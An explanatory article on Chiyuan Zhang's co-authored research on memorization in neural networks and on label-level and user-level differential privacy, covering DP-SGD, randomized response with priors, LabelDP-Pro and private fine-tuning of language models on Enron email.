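# Chiyuan Zhang's research on label-level and user-level differential privacy

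## Memorization and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that changing any one protected item in a dataset will barely change the probabilities of a computation's possible results. In machine learning, it limits what a trained model can reveal about its training data. Chiyuan Zhang, a researcher at Google Research with a 2018 doctorate from MIT, has co-written papers on training models under this guarantee and on the problem it addresses, memorization, which is a model's retention of particular training records as opposed to general patterns. The two lines of work overlap in time. His bibliography page on dblp, *Chiyuan Zhang*, dates his first paper on protecting labels to February 2021, a paper on duplicated training text to that July, and one on measuring memorization to that December.

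### How much models memorize

The earliest of these findings concerned image classifiers. It came from a simple test that Zhang, then an intern at Google Brain, and four co-authors presented at a conference in 2017. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label (the class name attached to an image) in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with a random one. A random label has no connection to its picture, so a network can get it right only by memorizing it. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on new test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and it scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of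 about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

The team intended this result for learning theory, where *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle. For privacy, it shows only that ordinary networks have room to store every label they train on. A good test score is not evidence that a network hasn't stored them.

A classifier can leak a label it has memorized, and a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can leak whole passages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. They drew sequences of up to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each,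 and had it continue with its most likely token at each step. They counted a sequence as extractable if the model reproduced the missing 50 tokens exactly.

The rate rose with model size, the number of times a sequence occurred in the training data, and prompt length. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of sequences that occurred 100 times. The largest model reproduced 33% of the test sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. An auditor who tries only short prompts will therefore miss much of what a model has stored.

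Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having memorized it. To allow for this, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a family of models with different training data. The largest GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the GPT-Neo model's completions came from memorization. These percentages do not describe the Pile as a whole, because the team deliberately over-represented repeated text in the sample. From a uniform sample, the team estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2. The OPT models, whose developers had removed duplicates from training data that partly overlapped with the Pile, showed similar trends but memorized far less.

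Extraction counts treat a software licence and a private letter alike. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates them. For a document x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Common text scores low, because a model can learn it from other documents. To estimate the averages, the team trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, every model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any one document was thus in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300.

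A news notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained with it predicted its tokens 65 percentage points more accurately than models trained without it. Two stock-option notices that followed a common template scored about 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). The models had only about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over their data, many more than is usual for large models, so these scores do not apply to current systems. The definition of the score still applies, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it unchanged.

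Extraction is also possible from commercial systems with safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire in-copyright novels, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper covers fourteen books, uses a procedure adapted to each model, and avoids ranking the models by how much they memorize. Famous novels probably occur many times in web data, so the result is better evidence about the memorization of repeated text than about the memorization of a letter that occurs once.

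### Two remedies without a bound

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces how much of it a model copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web text collection. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original collection and on two cleaned versions, then generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt. After one pass over the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original collection belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.19% or 0.14% for the models trained on cleaned data, depending on the cleaning method. Cleaning the data did not reduce the models' quality on ordinary text.

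The reduction is about tenfold, but the method does not show how much memorization remains for a given record. When Carlini and colleagues tested these models, deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies in the original data but not for those with more, probably because no practical definition of a duplicate catches every variant. A more fundamental limit is that deduplication leaves one copy of everything, including a medical note that occurs only once. Text with few or no duplicates tends to score highest on the counterfactual measure of Zhang and colleagues.

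Blocking works on the model's output. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that checks each proposed token and rejects it if it would complete a short run of words from the training data. The filter stops every such run but lets near-copies through. The models they tested still produced the same passages with a changed spelling, different punctuation or a synonym. When the team counted close matches as well as exact ones, they found more memorized passages in unfiltered output, in the worst case twice as many. A filter also leaves the memorized text in the model's parameters, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter.

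### The definition

A bound has to come from the training procedure itself. Training is random (in the order of the data, for instance), so the same dataset can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. Call the procedure A. It satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

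Neighbouring datasets differ in only one protected item. S can be any set of outcomes, such as all the models that complete a given sentence with a particular patient's name. The inequality holds with D and D′ in either order, so one item cannot make an outcome much more or less likely.

ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Because ε is in an exponent, increasing it weakens the guarantee exponentially. The table ignores δ and shows two consequences of ε. The first is how probable an outcome can become when the item is included, if its probability without the item is 1 in 10,000. The second is how confident an observer of the model can become that the item was in the data, starting from even odds.

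| ε | e^ε | Highest probability of the rare outcome | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73% |
| 3 | about 20 | 20 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 8 | about 2,981 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the formula alone rules out very little. But it only bounds the worst case, and actual leakage may be far lower, so researchers also run memorization tests on privately trained models. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, reports that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, while deep learning practitioners accept values up to about 10.

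The allowance δ covers outcomes for which the e^ε bound does not hold. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. With n records, it would expose δ·n of them on average, so the usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n. For a million records, a δ of one in a million is too large because it would allow one exposed record on average.

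Unlike a filter, this guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken it. However, the bound covers only one protected item, so it does not directly cover a sentence that occurs in 500 records. Group privacy extends the bound to several records at once, but the bound weakens as the number of records grows. Carlini and colleagues describe DP as ineffective against the memorization of highly duplicated text.

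"Differ in one item" has more than one meaning. Under the add-or-remove convention, one dataset has an item that the other lacks. Under replace-one, both datasets are the same size, and one item has a different value in each. For a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with ε = 3 under add-or-remove has roughly ε = 6 under replace-one. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore call the replace-one guarantee about twice as strong at the same ε. Two published budgets are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

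### One step of private training

The standard way to meet the definition is DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues set out its now usual form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training a network in many small steps. Each step uses gradients, which are lists of numbers that indicate how to change every parameter to reduce the error on given data. With N records in the dataset and about L of them in each step, one step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

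1. **Compute gradients.** Pick each record at random with probability L/N, and compute a separate gradient g for every record picked.
2. **Clip.** Choose a limit C. If the length ‖g‖ of a gradient exceeds C, scale it down to C; otherwise leave it alone. In a formula, replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. **Sum** the clipped gradients.
4. **Add noise.** To every number in the sum, add a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ sets the noise level.
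5. **Update.** Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping limits how much any one record can change the sum of the gradients. Without that limit, no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide a record, because an unusual one can have a very large gradient. With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 50 to length 1, so adding or removing any record changes the sum by at most 1. The noise is proportional to C, so it blurs the difference between the sums with and without the record.

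Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter way of adding up the total. For 10,000 steps on 1% of the data each, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34. The training run and its noise are the same in both cases, so a reported ε depends on the accounting as well as on the training.

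DP-SGD reduces accuracy because clipping distorts the gradients and noise hides part of the signal. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists a significant loss of performance among the drawbacks of DP-SGD, along with high sensitivity to the clipping limit, noise level, learning rate and batch size.

### Choosing the privacy unit

Before setting any of these numbers, whoever trains the model has to choose the privacy unit, which is the item to be protected. The formula works with any choice. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict a diagnosis from the rest of an admission record, and one patient has twelve admissions in the data.

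Label DP protects the diagnosis on one admission. Neighbouring datasets contain the same admissions and differ in a single diagnosis, and the guarantee treats the patient's age, dates and test results as known. It suits cases where the likely attacker, perhaps an insurer, has the admission files but not the diagnoses. It also permits methods that need less computation than DP-SGD, such as randomized response, which deliberately reports some labels wrongly. Label DP is the wrong choice if the admission itself is secret, as it may be at a psychiatric clinic.

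Record-level DP protects one admission, including the fact that it took place. But the patient's other eleven admissions stay in both datasets, and if all twelve record the same chronic illness, hiding one of them conceals little. Chua, Huang and colleagues, including Zhang, object in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) that people who contribute more records get weaker protection.

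User-level DP protects all twelve admissions together. Neighbouring datasets differ by everything one patient contributed, so the guarantee covers whether the patient was ever in the data, and it is the same for someone with one admission as for someone with fifty. It is the most demanding of the three because the training procedure has to hide a larger change. The guarantee groups records by who contributed them, even if they contain information about someone else. If a sister's file mentions the patient's hereditary disease, that sentence counts as the sister's data.

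## Training when only the labels are private

*Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021), which Zhang co-wrote, describes three cases that suit label DP. An advertising company knows which ads it showed to whom, but a conversion (such as a purchase that follows an ad) reveals what a person wants. A streaming service knows what its customers chose to watch, but their ratings are private. Survey respondents may not mind giving their age and gender but want to hide their income.

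Advertising once looked like the most immediate use, because several browser makers had proposed systems for reporting conversions privately. Chrome's Attribution Reporting API could randomize the outcome of each ad and report it separately, and Google's *Attribution Reporting for mobile overview* lists training machine-learning models among the uses of such reports. In October 2025 Google decided to retire the API, citing low adoption of this and related technologies (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Removal has been slow because a few widespread advertising scripts still call the API. A June 2026 update to the removal plan puts its use at 19.7% of page loads (Lin, 2025, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*), and the September release notes still list it as planned for removal (Google, 2026, *Chrome 153*). Firefox's experiment never went live, according to Mozilla's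 *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*.

The proposed successor is W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard. Chrome engineers announced a prototype in *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025). Under the draft, the browser would give the advertiser's site an encrypted report of each conversion. The site could not read these reports, but it could pass them to a service that sums them and adds noise to the totals. An advertiser would learn roughly how many conversions followed each group of ads, but would not get a noisy label for each ad. Most of the methods below need a label for every record, so in advertising they now mainly suit a company that already holds the conversions.

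### Randomized response with a prior

The simplest way to protect a label is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to deal with evasive answers in surveys. With K possible labels, the probabilities are

Pr[report the true label] = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

Pr[report a given other label] = 1 / (e^ε + K − 1)

The first probability is e^ε times the second, so changing the true label changes the probability of any report by at most that factor. This is label DP with δ = 0. The trainer randomizes each label once, before training, and can then train any network for any number of passes without further privacy loss, unlike with DP-SGD.

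The drawback of randomized response is noise. With 10 classes and ε = 1, it reports the true label only 23% of the time. But some labels are often implausible to begin with. For example, a picture with a lot of sky probably doesn't show a frog. For each record, Ghazi and colleagues' method, RRWithPrior, uses a prior, which is a probability assigned to each label without looking at the true one.

1. Rank the labels by prior probability.
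2. For every k from 1 to K, compute w_k = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) × (total prior probability of the top k labels).
3. Choose the k with the largest w_k, and keep only the top k labels.
4. If the true label is among them, apply randomized response to the kept labels alone. If it is not, report one of the kept labels at random.

If the prior is accurate, w_k is the chance that the report is correct. Suppose ε = 1 and the prior gives probability 0.6 to one label, 0.3 to a second and 0.0125 to each of the other eight.

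| Labels kept (k) | Chance that the true label is among them | Chance of reporting it if it is | Chance of a correct report (w_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | 91.25% | 58% | 53% |
| 10 | 100% | 23% | 23% |

Keeping two labels is best, and it nearly triples the accuracy of plain randomized response at the same ε. Reports are always wrong for the 10% of records whose true label lies outside the kept pair. A bad prior lowers accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy, because the choice of k ignores the true label, and within the kept set no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another.

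No other procedure with the same ε and the same prior reports the true label more often. To see why, let q_y be the chance of reporting label y when y is true. The privacy condition requires that when some other label is true, y still comes up with probability at least e^(−ε) · q_y. The probabilities of all reports add up to 1, so for every label y

q_y + e^(−ε) · (sum of q over the other labels) ≤ 1

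The goal is to maximize the average of q_y weighted by the prior. Both the goal and the limits are linear, so a best solution lies at a corner of the region the limits allow. At each corner other than zero, the labels in some set Y of size |Y| have q_y = e^ε / (e^ε + |Y| − 1), and all other labels have q_y = 0. The best set of a given size contains the labels with the highest priors, and RRWithPrior searches through exactly these sets.

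A correct report can still be uninformative. At ε = 0.1 in the same example, k = 1 gives the largest w_k, so the method reports the first label regardless of the true one. The training labels then add no information beyond the prior.

### Where the prior comes from

A trainer without a prior can build one during training. Multi-stage training, or LP-MST, splits the records into parts without looking at their labels. It applies plain randomized response to the labels in the first part and trains a model on the randomized labels. That model predicts label probabilities for the inputs in the second part, and RRWithPrior uses these as priors when it randomizes that part's labels. The next model trains on the randomized labels from both parts, and further stages repeat the process.

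The whole procedure uses no more of the privacy budget than a single use of RRWithPrior. If two datasets differ only in one label in the second part, the first stage runs identically on both. The second stage puts that label through RRWithPrior once, so changing it alters the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. Every later step uses the report instead of the label. Randomizing the same label again at each stage would use more of the budget.

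In one CIFAR-10 run at ε = 2, the first stage used 65% of the images. The true label was among the resulting model's top two guesses for about 90% of test images, and RRWithPrior kept 1.86 labels on average in the second stage. Many reported labels are still wrong, and Zhang's 2016 experiment with random labels showed that a network can memorize wrong labels as easily as right ones. Memorization here harms accuracy but not privacy, since the labels are already noisy. To limit the harm, Ghazi and colleagues used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Other techniques for noisy labels would work too. *XMix* (2026) proposes one and points out that learning from randomized response is the same problem as learning from labels with uniform random errors.

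| ε | CIFAR-10, one stage | CIFAR-10, two stages | CIFAR-100, one stage | CIFAR-100, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.96% | 63.67% | – | – |
| 2 | 82.38% | 86.05% | – | – |
| 3 | 89.89% | 92.19% | 20.96% | 28.74% |
| 4 | 92.58% | 93.37% | 46.28% | 50.15% |
| 8 | 94.70% | 94.52% | 73.59% | 74.14% |
| No privacy | 94.96% | – | 76.38% | – |

One stage is plain randomized response. The second stage helps most when the noise is heavy, and at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 it no longer helps. A third stage added 1 to 2 points in the cases the team tried. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is much harder because the noise grows with the number of labels. At ε = 3, randomized response keeps the true label 69% of the time with 10 classes and 17% with 100. On MovieLens, a set of a million film ratings, two-stage training at ε = 3 gave a root-mean-square error of 0.891, compared with 0.902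 for one stage and 0.868 without privacy. The team chose its training settings by trial on the data and did not count that search toward the privacy budget, so the stated ε values cover only the final run.

For images, the inputs can supply a prior. Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels, and images of the same kind of object tend to be close together in the network's internal representation. The team grouped the training images into 50 or 100 clusters, counted the labels in each cluster, added noise to the counts and used the resulting proportions as the prior for every image in the cluster. The privacy budget has to cover both the counts and RRWithPrior, since each uses the labels. The counts need only ε = 0.05 or less, because each one covers hundreds of images. Cluster priors raised accuracy considerably at small budgets but lowered it at ε = 8, where plain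 randomized response is nearly always right and discarding a true label does more harm than the noise.

### The comparison with DP-SGD

The 2021 paper reported a lead of about 20 percentage points over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. At ε = 3, two-stage training reached 92.19%, compared with 69.3% for the best earlier private result. In their 2022 blog post *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, which has the same title as the paper, Manurangsi and Zhang call this "not a strictly fair comparison" because DP-SGD protects the images as well as the labels.

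The networks also differed. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every record, which took so much computation that earlier teams used small networks. One of these reached only 76.6% accuracy without any privacy, while the label DP team used a standard network that reached 95%. The ε values also meant different things, because the DP-SGD results used the add-or-remove convention and label DP replaces one label with another.

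DP-SGD has improved since then. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De et al., 2022) reported 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without outside data. Two-stage training reached 94.52% at the same budget, about 13 points higher. Label DP therefore still improves accuracy at moderate budgets when only the labels need protection, but the 2021 figures overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to protect the inputs too.

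Theory gives a more limited advantage. Ghazi and colleagues analysed convex problems, in which the error has no false minima for training to get stuck in. Let n be the number of records, p the number of parameters and K the number of labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these bounds limit how much worse a private model can be than the best possible one:

Label DP: K / (ε√n)

Record-level DP: 1/√n + √p / (εn)

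The label DP bound does not contain p, the number of model parameters. The method randomizes labels and then corrects each gradient so that it is right on average, and the remaining error depends on the number of labels, not on p. DP-SGD instead adds noise to every parameter, and no record-level method can avoid the √p term.

But the label DP bound is the smaller of the two only when p exceeds roughly K²n, which is 5 million parameters for 10 classes and 50,000 records. Allowing a small δ replaces K with √K in the bound and lowers the threshold to about Kn, or 500,000 parameters. Many neural networks are larger than that, but their training losses are not convex, so the result is only suggestive for them.

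### Small privacy budgets

Randomized response works poorly when ε is small. With 10 classes and ε = 0.5, more than 84% of the reported labels are wrong. This is partly because it adds noise to each label separately, which hides the true labels even from the trainer. A trusted trainer can combine the true labels first and add noise only to the result, as DP-SGD does with gradients. But DP-SGD also protects the inputs, which label DP doesn't require.

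*LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, including Zhang, 2024) uses the known inputs to remove some of DP-SGD's noise. For a given input, the trainer can compute the gradient that each possible label would produce, without knowing which label is true. With 10 classes, each record has 10 candidate gradients. The true average gradient for a batch is a weighted average of such candidates, but the noisy gradient usually isn't. LabelDP-Pro therefore runs an ordinary DP-SGD step and then replaces the noisy gradient with the nearest weighted average of candidates. This correction needs only inputs and a gradient that is already private, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

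In practice, the method computes the candidates from a second, independent batch. Using the original batch would reveal which records were in it, and the trainer would lose the privacy benefit of random sampling. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 91.1% with the second batch and 65.9% with the original, compared with 85.6% for plain DP-SGD. The method is slow because finding the nearest point takes about 200 rounds of calculation for each training step.

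The table compares it with the alternatives on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| ε | Two-stage training | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 35.8% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% |

Randomizing labels becomes the better choice somewhere between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, most of the gain over two-stage training comes from switching to DP-SGD, and the projection adds only 2.4 points and 1 point, respectively. At ε = 0.5, the switch adds 1.1 points and the projection another 3.3. The projection helps most at ε = 0.05, where DP-SGD alone does no better than guessing and LabelDP-Pro reaches 16.0%. When the classifier starts from self-supervised features, the projection adds less than 1 point at every budget tested from ε = 0.02 up. At ε = 0.18, DP-SGD reaches 86.4% on these features and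 LabelDP-Pro reaches 86.6%, so ordinary DP-SGD is probably enough for image data with good features.

The paper's margins over plain randomized response deserve less weight. At ε = 1, its baseline for that method scored 17.0% on CIFAR-10, while the 2021 paper reported 59.96% for the same method. Two-stage training scored about the same in both papers. With self-supervised features, the baseline scored 6.0% or less at every budget up to ε = 0.5. This is worse than guessing and suggests that the network trained poorly on the noisy labels.

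The projection helped more on advertising data. Ghazi and colleagues used 30 days of traffic from the advertising company Criteo. Each record is one ad shown to one user, and its label is whether a conversion followed. They trained on 200,000 users, tested on another 50,000, and protected all of a user's labels together. Each user contributed exactly 2, 5 or 10 records, with records repeated for users who had fewer. Randomized response must divide the privacy budget among a user's records. With 10 records and ε = 1, each label gets 0.1, and a randomized yes-or-no label is correct only 52.5% of the time. DP-SGD and LabelDP-Pro avoid this division by computing one gradient per user. The scores below are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random ad that led to a conversion above a random one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

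| Records per user | ε | Randomized response | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.686 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.789 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.804 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.544 | 0.652 | 0.751 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.712 | 0.768 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.773 |

The score was about 0.82 without privacy. LabelDP-Pro scored nearly as high even at ε = 0.1, and randomized response beat it only with two records per user and a large ε. This is the best evidence for the method because the data are realistic, as is the need to protect several labels per person. However, it comes from a single dataset, and the guarantee still does not protect the inputs, including the fact that a user saw a particular ad.

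### Guessing labels from inputs

Known inputs often give the label away. If a hospital record lists insulin among the patient's medicines, anyone can guess the diagnosis, and a model trained with label DP may make such guesses easier by learning which inputs go with which illnesses. Wu and colleagues (2023) put the worry into the title of a paper, *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*

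Label differential privacy cannot prevent every correct guess of a private label, because it limits only what a person's own label adds. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's input and every other record in the data, and uses them to estimate a 90% chance of diabetes, or odds of 9 to 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e, raising them to no more than about 24 to 1, or 96%. An attack that guesses 90% of labels correctly therefore does not prove that the guarantee has failed. Its accuracy should be compared with how well the attacker would do if the model had never used that patient's label.

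This answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but it may not satisfy the patient. If a model shows that nearly everyone on a certain drug has a certain illness, it exposes people on that drug whether or not their records were in the training data. A smaller ε does not directly address that harm, so an organization that considers it unacceptable has to restrict who can use the model or what it predicts.

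An audit can test whether an implementation leaks more than its stated ε allows. The auditor attacks the model, and the attack's success rate gives a lower bound on the true ε. Malek and colleagues did this in 2021 by planting records with random yes-or-no labels. A random label can't be predicted from its input, so an attack that reliably guesses more than 50% of them correctly must be getting information from the model. However, this method requires the auditor to alter the training data. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes a label inference attack that avoids this because it can run entirely after training. With either method, a weak attack result does not prove that the guarantee holds.

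### Numbers, mixed inputs and preferences

The methods so far assume a fixed list of classes. When the label is a number, such as an income or the value of a purchase, a report that is slightly off does far less damage than one that is far off, but plain randomized response does not account for this. In *Regression with Label Differential Privacy* (2023), Zhang and his Google co-authors addressed the problem by grouping nearby values into bins and randomizing among the bins. *RPWithPrior* (2026) is a more recent method for the same problem.

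Inputs can also be partly sensitive. An advertiser may know which product an ad showed but not which other sites the user has visited. For such data, *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024), which Zhang co-authored, treats some input columns as known and protects the rest along with the label.

Human preferences are a newer kind of private label. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and a choice can reveal a political or religious view. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies randomized response to each choice before the learning algorithm receives it. At ε = 1, this reverses 27% of the choices. The guarantee covers only the choice and treats the question and both answers as known. If the question came from someone's private conversation, it needs separate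 protection.

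## Fine-tuning language models so that each user is protected

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller, specialized collection of text. In many of these collections, such as a company's email, a few people wrote a large share of the records. Most work on private fine-tuning has used record-level DP, which protects those people least. Chua and colleagues measured the trade-offs of giving everyone the same protection.

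### How protection weakens with each record

Their main dataset was a public archive of emails by employees of the Enron Corporation. After cleaning, it had 240,173 training records from about 18,000 senders. The median sender had 2 records, the mean was 13.2 and the maximum was 5,049. Some of this spread arose because the team made a separate record for every recipient of an email.

Group privacy shows what a record-level guarantee means for a sender with k records. Take a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for one record, and remove the sender's records one at a time. Each removal multiplies the bound by another e^ε and adds another δ, and the earlier δ terms grow along with it. After k removals:

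ε for k records = kε

δ for k records = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose the record-level guarantee has ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million. For the median sender, who has two records, an outcome can become up to e² (about 7.4) times as likely, and δ rises to 3.7 in a million. For a sender with 13 records, the factor is e¹³, or about 442,000, and δ is 0.26. For the sender with 5,049 records, δ is far above 1, so the rule gives no guarantee.

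The rule holds for any procedure, which makes it loose for DP-SGD, where a sender's 13 records rarely land in the same training batch. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to compute a tight bound that accounts for this. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares the two calculations for 2,000 training steps, each on 1% of the data. At a fixed final δ, ε grew exponentially with the number of records per user under the simple rule, because the rule has to start from a tiny record-level δ, which raises the record-level ε. With the tight calculation, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of records. Heavy contributors still get less protection than light ones, but the gap is much smaller than the simple rule implies.

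### Two ways to protect a whole user

Chua and colleagues compared two methods that satisfy user-level DP under the add-or-remove convention. The first, Group Privacy, needs few changes to ordinary DP-SGD.

1. Keep k records from each user and discard the rest.
2. Use the tight calculation to find a noise level that hides k records at once.
3. Run DP-SGD on the remaining records with that noise.

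The second method, User-wise DP-SGD, treats each user as if they were a single record. It sets the noise level as ordinary DP-SGD would for a dataset with that many records, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of users.
2. Take k records from each user in the batch and average their gradients.
3. Clip each average to length C, then sum, add noise and update the model as in DP-SGD.

In User-wise DP-SGD, a user can change the sum by at most C, however many of their records are averaged, so raising k does not weaken privacy. Under Group Privacy, a user's k records can together change the sum by up to kC, so a larger k needs more noise. User-wise DP-SGD can draw different records from the same user at each step, while Group Privacy with k = 10 would use only ten of the most active sender's 5,049 records.

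### Which records, and how many

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 125 million parameters, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They scored the results by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 30 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones.

They first varied which records to take from each user. Under Group Privacy with k = 10, the longest emails gave the best score at every budget, but beat random emails by only 0.13 to 0.28 points. For User-wise DP-SGD, the best choice was to join all of a user's emails into one document and take random chunks of it. At ε = 1 this scored 34.01, against 34.22 for random emails and 35.68 for the shortest ones. None of these choices weakens the privacy guarantee, because each user's selection depends only on that user's text and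 the public model.

The effect of k is less regular than the paper's summary suggests. These are the Enron perplexities:

| Method | ε | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Privacy | 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| Group Privacy | 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 |
| Group Privacy | 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| Group Privacy | No noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |
| User-wise DP-SGD | 1 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 |
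| User-wise DP-SGD | 3 | 31.31 | 31.92 | 31.32 |
| User-wise DP-SGD | 8 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 |
| User-wise DP-SGD | No noise | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 |

For Group Privacy, k = 5 is best at ε = 1 and 3, and k = 2 is worst at every budget, although Chua and colleagues conclude that a smaller k is generally better at ε = 1 and 3. For User-wise DP-SGD, the steady improvement they describe as k rises occurs only without noise. At every private budget, k = 5 scores worse than k = 2.

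The second dataset, BookSum, contains book summaries but does not name the books' authors, so the team protected all the summaries of each book together. The choice of k hardly matters on this dataset. Under User-wise DP-SGD at ε = 1, the score improves from 27.62 at k = 2 to 27.38 at k = 5, and only to 27.33 at k = 50. Under Group Privacy, most of the differences are too small to interpret, since two tables in the paper give 27.31 and 27.45 for what appears to be the same setting. The score of 29.68 at k = 50 and ε = 3 probably comes from a failed run, since the score is better, at 27.49, under the stricter ε = 1.

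### The methods differ less than privacy costs

For the final comparison, the team also tuned the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and clipping limit for each method.

| ε | Enron, Group Privacy | Enron, User-wise | BookSum, Group Privacy | BookSum, User-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
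| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User-wise DP-SGD does better in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2 points. The Enron result at ε = 8 is doubtful, because Group Privacy scored 28.23 in the earlier test with the ten longest emails, which is better than both figures in the table. A second set of Enron runs with a different fine-tuning recipe supports the ranking, with User-wise DP-SGD ahead by 0.23 to 0.32 points at all three privacy budgets.

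Without noise, the same model reaches a perplexity of about 19 on Enron. User-level protection raises that by about 14 points at ε = 1, while the choice of method changes it by only 0.14. Even at ε = 8, protection adds about 9 points. Convenience is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between the methods. Group Privacy is easier to add to an existing DP-SGD system, but it is more sensitive to the clipping limit. Both methods took only 4% to 9% longer per step than ordinary training.

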